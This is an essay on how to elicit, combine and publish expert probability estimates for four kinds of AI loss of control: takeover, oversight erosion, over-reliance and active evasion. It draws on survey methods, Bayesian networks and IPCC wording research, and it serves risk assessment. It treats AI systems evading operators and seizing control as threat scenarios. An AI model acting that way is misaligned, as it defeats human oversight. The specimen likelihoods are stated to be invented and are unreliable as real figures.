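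Assessors could try to correct for the pull toward equal shares by asking in two ways. Half the panel would estimate the likelihood of takeover as a yes-or-no question. The other half would divide 100% among five exclusive categories: takeover, active evasion without takeover, oversight erosion without either, over-reliance alone, and none of the four. In the model, the first half puts takeover at 14% and the second at 8%. The equal shares are 50% and 20%, 30 points apart, so the 6-point gap between the answers implies w = 6/30 = 0.2. Removing the pull from the first answer gives (14 − 10)/0.8 = 5%, the original belief.

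There is preliminary evidence that corrections based on such a model help. But with 30 experts in each half, a gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance, and the calculation assumes the pull is equally strong in both halves. It would be safer to publish both raw answers and present the correction as a test of how much the format matters.

Asking for a range instead of a single number does not solve the problem. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people without special training gave lower and upper probabilities, which also depended on how many categories they had in mind. The climate scientists' intervals for tipping points may have had the same weakness, though the scientists' knowledge of the subject would have reduced it.

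### What happened in two AI surveys

In August 2020, an online survey asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The researchers then estimated the probability that each of several scenarios was the one that occurred. Of the 135 people invited, 75 responded.

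The questionnaire described five scenarios:

- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Many AI systems accidentally learn during training to seek influence, and people lose all influence over the future once the systems are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
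- Developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war.

The sixth option, "other scenarios", had the highest median, at 20%. The medians for the five described scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%. The means were 15% to 18% for those five and 25% for "other scenarios", not far from the figure of about 17% that each option would get in an equal split.

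This looks like the drift that Fox and Clemen describe, but individual answers were far from equal, and much of the similarity came from averaging people who disagreed. About 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Drift may still have contributed, since respondents were very unsure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guesses) to 6 (complete certainty). The organisers could have tested for drift by showing half of the respondents a list that divided the same futures differently.

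The medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, although the options were meant to cover every possibility. This can happen even when each expert's answers add up to 100%. For example, if three experts each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the others, the median for every scenario is 10%, and the medians add up to 30%.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Total |
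|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Second expert | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Third expert | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

Each scenario has one strong supporter, whose view the median doesn't reflect. Medians can also add up to more than 100%. If the three experts had answered 50–50–0, 50–0–50 and 0–50–50, every median would be 50% and the total would be 150%. Means add up correctly as long as everyone answers every question, but a few extreme answers can change them a lot.

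Assessors who want a median for a group of scenarios should therefore add up each expert's answers before taking the median. In the 2020 survey, the median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems take or erode people's influence. Adding the three scenarios' medians would have given at most 37.5%.

The organisers also acknowledged that the scenarios were not clearly mutually exclusive. Their definition of an AI catastrophe included any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing or using AI differently. A nuclear war could count if nobody had built the AI system that would have prevented it. The organisers intended this but conceded that their instructions left it unclear, so respondents may have differed in whether they were thinking about too much AI or too little.

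The question was conditional on a catastrophe having happened, so even perfect answers would not have been separate likelihoods. Suppose two experts both give a scenario 12%, but the first thinks the probability of any AI catastrophe is 1% and the second thinks it is 50%. The first then considers the scenario 0.12% likely overall, and the second considers it 6% likely.

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. The second median was higher even though any catastrophe that fits the second question also fits the first.

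Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Many people also choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so a small change in opinion can double a median. But a plausible explanation from support theory is that mentioning a mechanism made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Anyone who asks about a notion and one of its subcategories in separate surveys therefore risks getting a higher figure for "active evasion that leads to takeover" than for active evasion.

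### A questionnaire for the four notions

Assessors can measure some of these effects and reduce others, but they cannot remove them. All the experts should read the same definitions of the four events before answering. Half of the panel then gives the likelihood that at least one of the four occurs, followed by the four separate likelihoods. The other half gives the four separate likelihoods first. The order of the four notions should also vary from expert to expert, so that no notion always comes first.

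Suppose the experts who estimate the total first put it at 35% on average, and those who estimate the parts first put the total at 45%. If the experts were randomly assigned to the two groups and the groups were large enough, the difference of 10 percentage points would be an effect of the question order. An assessor who published only the average of 40% would hide that effect.

The descriptions need to be about equally long and vivid. According to Slovic and colleagues, people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate quiet ones. Participants judged homicide to be about as common as death from stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many people. Takeover is dramatic, like homicide, and over-reliance is quiet, like diabetes, so experts may misjudge their likelihoods in the same way. Describing takeover with a page about robot armies and over-reliance with one line about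 tax software would make this bias worse.

The questionnaire should also have two separate entries for futures outside the four notions. One covers futures in which people keep control, with several examples of how they might do so. The other covers futures in which people lose control in a way that meets none of the definitions, such as a lasting flash crash among AI systems. The experts should write down what they have in mind for this second entry, so that the assessors can see whether to add a fifth notion. The car experiment suggests that experts will still give this entry too low a likelihood, even though "other" ranked highest in 2020.

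### The form of the answers

Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of people's estimates for the parts exceeds their estimate for the whole by less when they estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. It may therefore help to ask experts in how many of 100 possible futures over-reliance occurs. The benefit may be smaller than for deaths or car trips, because nobody can observe those futures.

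All four questions should use the same form. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people used one of four ways to estimate how deadly various conditions were. The experimenters converted the estimates to deaths per 100,000 people affected.

| Question | Heart attacks | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| How many of every 100,000 people affected die? | 13,011 | 155 |
| Given the number affected, how many died? | 3,666 | 12 |
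| For each person who died, how many survived? | 131 | 14 |
| Given the number who died, how many survived? | 27,477 | 599 |
| Actual rate | 16,250 | 33 |

The estimates for heart attacks differ by a factor of about 200, but heart attacks are always rated deadlier than asthma. Experts' ranking of the four notions may likewise be more reliable than their numerical estimates, which is a reason to ask for a ranking as well.

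Experts usually give ranges that are too narrow. When people set limits that should contain the true value 98% of the time, between 20% and 50% of the true values fall outside them. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. Assessors can begin with practice questions whose answers are known, to show each expert how often her ranges miss. This may have only a limited effect, since participants in another experiment who had heard a 20-minute lecture on probability were still wrong 17% of the time when they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more.

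### Abstaining and revising

Experts should be able to skip a notion they know little about. People who know less about a subject are more inclined to give each option an equal share of the probability, so an engineer who has never studied public administration would probably do more harm than good by guessing about over-reliance in a tax authority. The 2020 survey asked respondents not to estimate any scenario they had considered for less than an hour, and the climate survey also let experts decline.

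However, abstentions make the estimates harder to compare. If 40 engineers estimate only active evasion and 20 social scientists estimate only over-reliance, the two medians may differ only because one profession is more pessimistic. Assessors can check this by comparing the two estimates among experts who answered both questions. They should also publish the number of answers for each notion and ask those who abstain for their reasons, because people who find a risk too far-fetched to estimate might have given it the lowest estimates.

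After an expert answers, a program can compare her total with her four separate likelihoods. The total cannot be lower than the largest of them or higher than their sum.

| | Takeover | Oversight erosion | Over-reliance | Active evasion | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5% | 20% | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| Second expert | 2% | 5% | 10% | 4% | 30% |
| Third expert | 5% | 20% | 30% | 15% | 45% |

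The first expert's total is impossible because it is lower than the 30% likelihood given for over-reliance alone. The second expert's total exceeds 21%, the sum of his separate likelihoods, perhaps because he included kinds of loss of control that the questionnaire does not define. The third expert's answers are consistent, but they could all be too high.

The program should show each expert the conflict without suggesting a correction. The first expert might raise her total to 40%, or she might realise that she had overestimated the likelihood of over-reliance and lower that figure to 20%. If the program raised the total to 30%, it would rule out the second possibility and assume that over-reliance occurs in every future that contains any of the other three. She should also be free to leave the conflict unresolved and explain why.

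Assessors should keep the original answers alongside the revised ones, because the revised answers alone don't show how experts resolved conflicts. If most experts raised their totals, they had probably forgotten some of the notions when they first thought about loss of control as a whole, but if most lowered their estimates for the parts, the detailed questions had probably inflated those estimates.

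## Asking experts how often the notions occur together

An expert can give consistent likelihoods for the four notions, and for at least one of them occurring, without revealing which notions she expects to occur together. A government that wants to know how often active evasion ends in takeover needs that information too. Specifying the probabilities of all 16 combinations takes 15 numbers, and the separate likelihoods supply only four. Adding a fifth notion would raise the requirement from 15 numbers to 31.

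Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) review the research on asking experts how uncertain quantities are linked in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*. They distinguish the burden of giving many answers from the difficulty of each answer when an expert has to keep several conditions in mind at once. Assessors can reduce both by making assumptions, but the resulting model may miss important features of the real world.

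### Why people misjudge overlaps

People tend to overestimate the probability that several things all happen, according to Werner and colleagues. Sometimes they even judge a combination to be more likely than one of its parts, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. Most thought it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The extra detail fits the description, but it can't make the combination more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

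An expert on AI might similarly give 5% to takeover and 7% to takeover that involves active evasion, because the evasion explains how a takeover could happen. A computer program can catch that mistake, but not a milder form in which she gives the combination 4% when her evidence supports only 2%.

People also see links that do not exist when examples of two things together come easily to mind, which psychologists call illusory correlation. Films about AI often show evasion and takeover together, which may influence experts too. Experts may also confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. In the earlier 100 futures, every takeover involves active evasion, but only 5 of the 15 futures with evasion contain a takeover. An expert who confused the two probabilities would conclude that evasion always leads to takeover.

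### Five ways to ask

Assessors can ask about the same overlap in several ways. The table uses the earlier figures of 20% for oversight erosion, 30% for over-reliance and 15% for both.

| Form | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | In how many of 100 futures do both occur? | 15 |
| Conditional probability | If oversight erodes, how likely is over-reliance? | 75% |
| Ratio | How many times likelier is over-reliance if oversight erodes than it is overall? | 2.5 |
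| Correlation | How strongly are the two linked, from −1 to 1? | 0.49 |
| Verbal level | Is the dependence zero, low, moderate, high or complete? | Between high and complete |

The ratio is the same in both directions, so confusing them doesn't change the answer. The likelihood of over-reliance rises from 30% to 75% if oversight erodes, and the likelihood of erosion rises from 20% to 50% if over-reliance occurs, so both become 2.5 times as likely. But the expert has to know which baseline to use, because erosion is 2.5 times as likely with over-reliance as it is overall, and 7 times as likely with over-reliance as without it. The climate survey of tipping points used ratios of this kind.

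### What the experiments found

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods of asking people how strongly two quantities are related. In two experiments, business students with some training in statistics judged pairs such as height and weight or a stock and a stock index. Asking directly for the correlation was more accurate than any other method. It rarely led to mathematically impossible answers, and the students found it easier than the alternatives.

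Werner and colleagues report that joint probabilities were the least accurate of six methods when experimenters compared them with real data, and that they often implied impossible correlations. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency. A seven-point verbal scale, from a very strong negative relationship to a very strong positive one, did well on both.

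These results do not show that assessors should ask experts for correlations between notions of loss of control. Height and weight vary continuously, and most people have seen thousands of examples of both. A notion of loss of control either occurs or does not, which can limit how high the correlation between two notions can be. If takeover has a likelihood of 5% and active evasion 15%, their correlation cannot exceed 0.55, even if every takeover involves evasion. An expert who believed that every takeover involves evasion might well give the correlation as 1.

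Other studies also disagree about how well people estimate correlations. One found that even trained statisticians had trouble estimating them from scatterplots. In another, 14 experts judged how sulphur dioxide emissions in Alabama were related to fine particles in the air. The three most accurate experts had estimated correlations directly, but conditional probabilities did better in a different comparison of the same answers. Werner and colleagues call the evidence that correlations are easier to understand "a signal rather than a strong conclusion", partly because most tests used simple examples.

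A conditional question about numbers of futures is probably the best main format for notions of loss of control, because it refers to events that the experts have already defined and because people find frequencies more natural than probabilities. Assessors can add a verbal question as a second method, since Clemen and colleagues found that averaging one person's results from several methods can improve accuracy.

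### Checking the answers

The weakness of asking experts for conditional probabilities is that their answers can be inconsistent, but a program can correct for much of this by filling in a table as they answer.

| | Over-reliance | No over-reliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight erosion | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| No oversight erosion | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

With these figures, the probability of erosion given over-reliance must be 15/30, or 50%, and the probability of over-reliance given erosion must be 15/20, or 75%. If the expert answered 80% to the first question, the overlap would be 80% of 30%, or 24%, which is impossible because she put erosion at only 20%. Her answer can be at most 20/30, or about 67%, unless she changes one of her separate likelihoods.

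The program would also flag an answer of 75% for erosion given over-reliance, because the overlap would be 22.5%, which is more than the 20% she gave for erosion itself. It would not flag an overlap that is too low but still possible, such as the 10% implied by an answer of 50% for over-reliance given erosion. For the most important pairs, assessors should therefore ask in both directions and compare the two overlaps.

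They can also ask how likely erosion is without over-reliance. The table implies 5/70, or about 7%. If the expert says 20%, her answers imply an overall likelihood of erosion of 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 20% = 29%, but she originally said 20%. She then has to decide which of her answers to change.

There is some evidence that such tables help. Werner and colleagues describe a 1983 study by Moskowitz and Sarin, who noticed that people gave inconsistent conditional probabilities. People performed much better when they were given a table of joint probabilities.

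### Dependence levels from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long used verbal levels to describe how much one human error raises the chance of another. An operator who has misread one gauge, for example, may be more likely to misread the next. Swain and Guttmann set out a method for this, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in their 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

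The engineer starts with k, the probability that the second task fails if the tasks are independent. She then chooses a level of dependence, which determines the probability that the second task fails given that the first has failed. The last column shows this probability for k = 0.05.

| Level | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.05 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.10 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.19 |
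| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.53 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |

Each formula is a weighted average of k and 1, with a weight on 1 of 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. For rare failures, the result depends far more on the chosen level of dependence than on k. If k is 0.001, even low dependence raises the probability to about 0.05, roughly fifty times as high.

These weights have no documented technical basis, according to Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Swain and Guttmann recommended revising them once data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from the mistakes of student operators who started up a simulated reactor. If the first task fails w times and both tasks fail m times, the weight is

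a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

If the first task fails 4 times and the second also fails in one of those cases, the weight is about 25% with k = 0.001. Yang and Park give eight pairs of tasks as examples, with weights from about 20% to 100%. Six of the eight weights rest on a single trial in which both tasks failed, so one more mistake could have changed them considerably. Yang and Park call their analysis preliminary, but the wide range suggests that a few fixed levels are too crude.

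The levels can also produce impossible answers for loss of control. If takeover has a likelihood of 5% and an expert chooses "high" for its dependence on active evasion, the formula gives a 53% chance of takeover given evasion. If evasion has a likelihood of 15%, the chance of both would be about 8%, which is more than the likelihood of takeover. The formula fails because k is meant to be the likelihood without dependence, whereas the 5% already includes takeovers that came about through evasion.

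Assessors can avoid this by always taking the rarer notion as given, because then no level can contradict the separate likelihoods. They would ask how strongly evasion depends on takeover and use evasion's 15% as k. "High" then gives 57.5% and an overlap of about 3%, and "complete" gives an overlap of 5%, meaning every takeover involves evasion.

### Modelling a shared cause

Assessors can also estimate an overlap through a shared cause, such as fast AI progress. For example, experts might give fast progress a probability of 40% and slow progress 60%, then estimate the probabilities of active evasion and oversight erosion in each case.

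| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active evasion | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Oversight erosion | 35% | 10% | 20% |
| Both, if nothing else links them | 10.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

The overall likelihood of evasion is 0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 5% = 15%, and the same calculation gives 20% for erosion. If the two were independent, both would occur in 3% of futures. Their shared cause raises this to 4.5%, and nobody has had to estimate the overlap directly.

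The earlier example had an overlap of 8%, so fast progress explains only 1.5 of the 5 percentage points above independence. The other 3.5 points suggest a further link, perhaps because one notion causes the other. Two levels of progress may also be too crude, and "fast" may include a small group of futures in which both notions are almost certain.

The reason oversight erosion and evasion occur together affects what a government should do. If poor supervision makes evasion easier, hiring better supervisors would reduce both risks. If the two only share a cause, better supervisors would reduce oversight erosion but might do little about evasion.

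With this model, experts give nine numbers for the four notions instead of 15. These are the probability of fast progress and two likelihoods for each notion. But AI capability and AI adoption are separate drivers. Two levels of each make four scenarios, so the experts would have to give three scenario probabilities and 16 likelihoods for the notions. This adds up to 19 numbers, four more than without a model.

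### Bayesian networks

Assessors can reduce the number again by using a Bayesian network, a diagram that lets them leave out links they consider unimportant. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines the network's nodes as events or states and its arrows as conditional dependencies. Experts estimate the probability of each node for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

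Suppose takeover and active evasion depend only on capability, over-reliance depends only on adoption, and oversight erosion depends on both. Takeover, evasion and over-reliance then need two likelihoods each, and erosion needs four. With the three scenario probabilities, experts must give 13 numbers, instead of the 19 needed if all four notions depended on both factors. This reduction comes entirely from the omitted dependencies, so it is only as reliable as the experts' reasons for omitting them.

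AI researchers have started to use Bayesian networks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents each of its risk scenarios as one, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends them for risks with overlapping pathways. Their use in AI risk management is still underexplored, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). The MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks) mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI, and how they relate. Even without numbers, such a map can help two experts who disagree about takeover trace their disagreement to a particular assumption.

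*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) identifies the difficulty of filling large networks with numbers as one problem. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. With a shortcut called noisy-OR, experts estimate only how likely each cause is to produce the effect on its own, and the causes are assumed to work independently. Suppose active evasion alone would lead to takeover 20% of the time, oversight erosion alone 5% and unlisted causes 1%. If both notions occur, the probability of takeover is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 25%.

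Werner and colleagues report an experiment on this method by Zagorecki and Druzdzel. Participants tested a simulated rock that could float, then estimated how each of three possible causes affected whether it floated. Their estimates were most accurate when they answered noisy-OR questions that allowed for unlisted causes, and least accurate when they gave conditional probabilities directly. But the method may be unsuitable for takeover. An agent that evades control while nobody is watching could be far more dangerous than the 25% estimate would imply, because each notion makes the other worse.

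The arrows in a Bayesian network also cannot form a loop, but oversight erosion and over-reliance can each cause the other. Assessors can handle this by giving each notion a separate node for each period, though every extra node requires more estimates. For example, the network could show erosion in 2030 leading to over-reliance in 2035, which could lead to further erosion by 2040.

### Combining several experts' answers

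Suppose one expert gives 10% to each of two notions and another gives 50% to each. Both think the notions are independent.

| | First notion | Second notion | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Second expert | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 13% | 47% |

An assessor who averaged only the separate likelihoods and then multiplied them would get an overlap of 9% instead of 13%, and a 51% likelihood of at least one notion occurring instead of 47%. Averaging the conditional probabilities also gives the wrong result. The experts give 10% and 50% for the second notion given the first, which average 30%, but the combined answers imply 13/30, or about 43%.

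The average links the two notions, though neither expert believes they are linked, because nobody knows which expert is right. If the first notion occurs, that supports the second expert's view, under which the other notion is also likely. The same happens with the two valves whose shared failure rate engineers do not know. If the experts disagreed in opposite directions about the two notions, with one giving 10% and 50% and the other 50% and 10%, the average overlap would be 5%, less than the 9% from multiplying the two average likelihoods.

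Some theorists therefore object to averaging, because they think that if every member of a group treats two events as independent, the group's answer should too. Werner and colleagues consider this requirement questionable unless there are structural reasons for the independence. For the two experts above, averaging complete sets of answers is better, because their disagreement is a real source of uncertainty. Assessors should therefore calculate the likelihood of every combination for each expert and then average the results. An expert who skipped one of the notions cannot contribute to its overlaps, so the published overlap may be based on fewer experts' answers than the separate likelihoods.

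Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that adding experts or methods can make estimates of correlation more accurate, though each addition helps less than the one before. Averaging only the most accurate experts' estimates reduced the error further. But in a rainfall study that Werner and colleagues describe, the experts who were best at estimating single quantities were not the best at judging how the amount and duration of rain were related. Practice questions used to choose experts should therefore include some about how often two things occur together, where the answer is known.

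Researchers should also publish how they combined the experts' answers. More than a third of the case studies that Werner and colleagues examined left this out.

### The fewest questions worth asking

If experts were asked about all six pairs as well as the four separate likelihoods, they would have to give ten numbers. Clemen and Reilly (1999) describe how to build a full model from separate distributions and pairwise correlations, using a formula called a copula to supply the rest. The choice of copula is an assumption about how often extreme events coincide. Werner and colleagues cite the wide use of the Gaussian copula in finance before the 2008 crash as an example of poor practice.

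For most purposes, three questions about overlap are enough:

1. Of 100 futures with oversight erosion, how many also contain over-reliance?
2. Of 100 futures with active evasion, how many also contain oversight erosion?
3. Of 100 futures with takeover, how many also contain active evasion?

In the running example, the answers are 75, about 53 and 100. Each question assumes that the rarer notion occurs, so no answer can contradict the separate likelihoods. The questions are ordered by how much they narrow the range for the likelihood that at least one notion occurs.

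These answers put the likelihood of at least one notion occurring between 35% and 42%. Assessors who want a single estimate can assume that the notions form a chain, from over-reliance to oversight erosion to active evasion to takeover, in which each depends directly only on its neighbours. For example, once someone knows whether oversight has eroded, learning about over-reliance should not change her estimate of evasion. The probability that none of the four occurs is then 65% × (73/80) × 1, or about 59%, so the likelihood of at least one is about 41%. This matches the result from the 100 futures but uses seven numbers instead of 15.

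The chain also gives a 7% overlap between active evasion and over-reliance, compared with 6% in the 100 futures. Assessors can test their assumption by asking some of the experts about that pair directly. If the answers are closer to 12%, they should drop the chain and publish the range.

A minimum is useful even if there is time for only the first question and the experts are unwilling to give an exact number. If they agree that at least half of the futures with oversight erosion also contain over-reliance, the overlap is at least 10%, and the highest possible total falls from 70% to 60%.

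## Writing and checking the published statement

Once the experts have answered, the assessors must fit the results on a page that a minister or journalist can read in a few minutes. Many readers will look only at the tables, so the definitions and warnings belong there rather than in a methods chapter.

### A statement with numbers

This specimen uses the invented likelihoods from the earlier examples. The ranges and confidence levels are invented too.

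| Notion | What counts | Deadline | Experts' average (range) | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | For a year, AI systems have the final say over a country's armed forces, or its food and energy, and no government can enforce an order against them | End of 2040 | 5% (1–10%) | Very low | Expert judgement; no past cases |
| Oversight erosion | For six months, supervisors of an AI system in an essential service miss most planted errors or cannot stop it within a day | End of 2040 | 20% (10–35%) | Low | Studies of how staff review AI systems' work |
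| Over-reliance | For a year, overruling an essential service's AI system, or a month without it, would cost at least $1.4 billion | End of 2040 | 30% (15–45%) | Low | Studies of users; outages and drills |
| Active evasion | For 30 days, an operator fails to stop an AI system that nobody told to evade control, and the damage reaches $1.4 billion | End of 2040 | 15% (5–30%) | Medium | Tests of AI models; incident reports |

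| Pair | Both occur | If the first occurs, so does the second | If the second occurs, so does the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight erosion, over-reliance | 15% | 75% | 50% |
| Active evasion, oversight erosion | 8% | 53% | 40% |
| Takeover, active evasion | 5% | 100% | 33% |

- At least one of the four occurs by the end of 2040: 41% (25–60%).
- Do not add the four likelihoods, because one future can count under several of them.

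Each range covers the middle 80% of the experts' answers, so it shows how much they disagree. Confidence reflects the quality of the evidence. Experts who all rely on the same weak study may agree closely, which would give a narrow range with low confidence.

An IPCC author could not state a likelihood when confidence is very low. The specimen can include the 5% likelihood of takeover only because that figure is what a panel of experts believes, and the column heading has to make that clear.

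The second table gives conditional probabilities in both directions because people confuse one direction with the other. The 41% is the average of the totals the experts gave directly. It is consistent with their other average answers, which allow any total from 35% to 42%.

### How readers understand likelihood words

Experiments on the IPCC's vocabulary suggest that many readers would greatly overestimate the probability if assessors replaced the 5% with "very unlikely". Assessors may want to use the phrase because it sounds less precise.

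For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that its authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table defining its probability words at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each probability word, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

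| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, words only or separate table | Median estimate, numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the text, the median reader drew no distinction between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70% in a sentence about past temperatures. Printing numbers beside the words still left 41% of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges, down from 53%. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, although double negatives in three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" may have caused some of the confusion.

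The result also holds outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numbers beside the probability terms brought estimates closer to the intended meaning and made people's interpretations more similar across languages.

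A separate table of definitions helps much less, partly because few people open it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) report in *Verbal probabilities* that participants in that international study clicked on the link to the table only one time in eight. They ran their own experiment with 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports. Participants gave a lowest and a highest probability for each term, and the researchers measured how far this range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader answered 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, or 53%. The average overlap was 32% without numbers and 66% with numbers in brackets after the term. Neither a table in a separate window nor a box that appeared under the mouse pointer substantially improved the overlap.

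Assessors could also choose ranges that match how people already use terms such as "likely". Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that many organisations have official vocabularies but few have been tested. When researchers applied ranges based on American readers' usage to British and Australian answers, about 40% of the answers fell within them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. Budescu recommends ranges based on usage, with no overlap between terms, and wants authors to print the range every time they use a term. Authors could narrow the range when they know more, as in "likely (65–75%)".

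A vaguely defined event makes a forecast hard to interpret, even when the probability is clear. The Illinois volunteers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. Other differences between the sentences may explain this, but Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define events as precisely as possible and to give probabilities mainly for unambiguous events. The "What counts" column is there to define each event precisely.

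### Do readers add the rows?

No experiment appears to have tested whether readers add the likelihoods of overlapping events. The closest studies use causes that exclude one another, so adding their likelihoods is correct, but the average reader's estimate is still too low.

In an experiment from *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022), all participants read that everyone had a 58% chance of a flea bite that causes an infection. They then used an unnumbered slider, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100, to judge how likely people were to catch the infection.

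| What participants read after the 58% | Average judgement |
|---|---|
| One type of flea causes all infections | 56 |
| Seven types of flea cause infections, without a figure for each | 61 |
| Seven types of flea cause infections, with a figure for each | 48 |

Listing the causes raised the judgement, as support theory predicts, but giving a small percentage for each cause lowered it. In another experiment, participants read that a medicine caused headaches in 70% of people through one protein. They rated headaches as less likely when they also read that a second protein caused them in a further 0.001%, although this made the total slightly higher.

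Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed these data and ran six new experiments. They found that most people answered close to the stated total, while a minority answered far below it and pulled the average down. Participants' explanations of their answers to the flea question showed that some had averaged the seven percentages, which gives about 8%. Those who mentioned the 58% showed no bias, though they may simply have read more carefully. In a test that listed 21 causes adding up to 96% without printing the total, people greatly underestimated the risk, and a pie chart only partly corrected this.

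Making the same mistake of averaging with the specimen's figures would give (5 + 20 + 30 + 15) / 4 = 17.5%, which is less than the likelihood of over-reliance alone. A warning against adding does not prevent averaging, so the line giving the 41% likelihood of at least one notion matters more than the warning. That line may work better above the table than below it. A pie chart would be wrong because it would show the notions as never overlapping. Assessors could draw 100 dots and colour the 41 that stand for futures in which at least one notion occurs, but they should test this on readers before relying on it.

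### A statement without numbers

Bodies that will not state probabilities, or cannot agree on them, can still publish a ranking of the notions by likelihood where the evidence supports one, a finding about each notion, and an account of how the notions relate. The findings below only illustrate the format.

Takeover is less likely by the end of 2040 than any of the other three kinds of loss of control (medium confidence). The evidence does not support ranking those three.

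| Notion | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | It would require AI systems considerably more capable than today's | Medium |
| Oversight erosion | It is becoming more likely as AI systems check more of one another's work | Low |
| Over-reliance | It is becoming more likely as services close their manual backups | Low |
| Active evasion | It is becoming more likely as companies deploy more agents | Medium |

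The next table is read from left to right, so its second row begins with "oversight erosion can cause takeover".

| | Takeover | Oversight erosion | Over-reliance | Active evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | | Does not cause | Can cause | Does not cause |
| Oversight erosion | Can cause | | Can cause | Can cause |
| Over-reliance | Can cause | Can cause | | Can cause |
| Active evasion | Can cause | Can cause | Can cause | |
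| Active evasion that ends in takeover | Is part of | Can cause | Can cause | Is part of |
| None of the four | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes |

None of the four notions contains or excludes another, so containment and exclusion appear only in the last two rows. These relations still constrain the likelihoods. For example, active evasion that ends in takeover cannot be more likely than takeover. Causation does not determine which likelihood is higher, because over-reliance could cause a takeover and be either more or less likely than one.

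The overall likelihood that at least one of the four kinds of loss of control will happen is harder to express in words. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* (2023) found no universally recognised method for combining likelihoods along a chain of events, and the assessments it covered used different methods. The specimen should therefore claim only what logic guarantees, which is that the overall likelihood is at least as high as that of the most likely kind.

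Several low risks can combine into one that isn't low, but readers may also assume that the combined risk must be low. Philosophers sometimes call this "checklist reasoning", according to *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*. In the numerical specimen, all four likelihoods are below 33%, so the IPCC would call each notion unlikely. But the likelihood of at least one is 41%, which the IPCC would call "about as likely as not". A statement that uses such words has to point out this difference.

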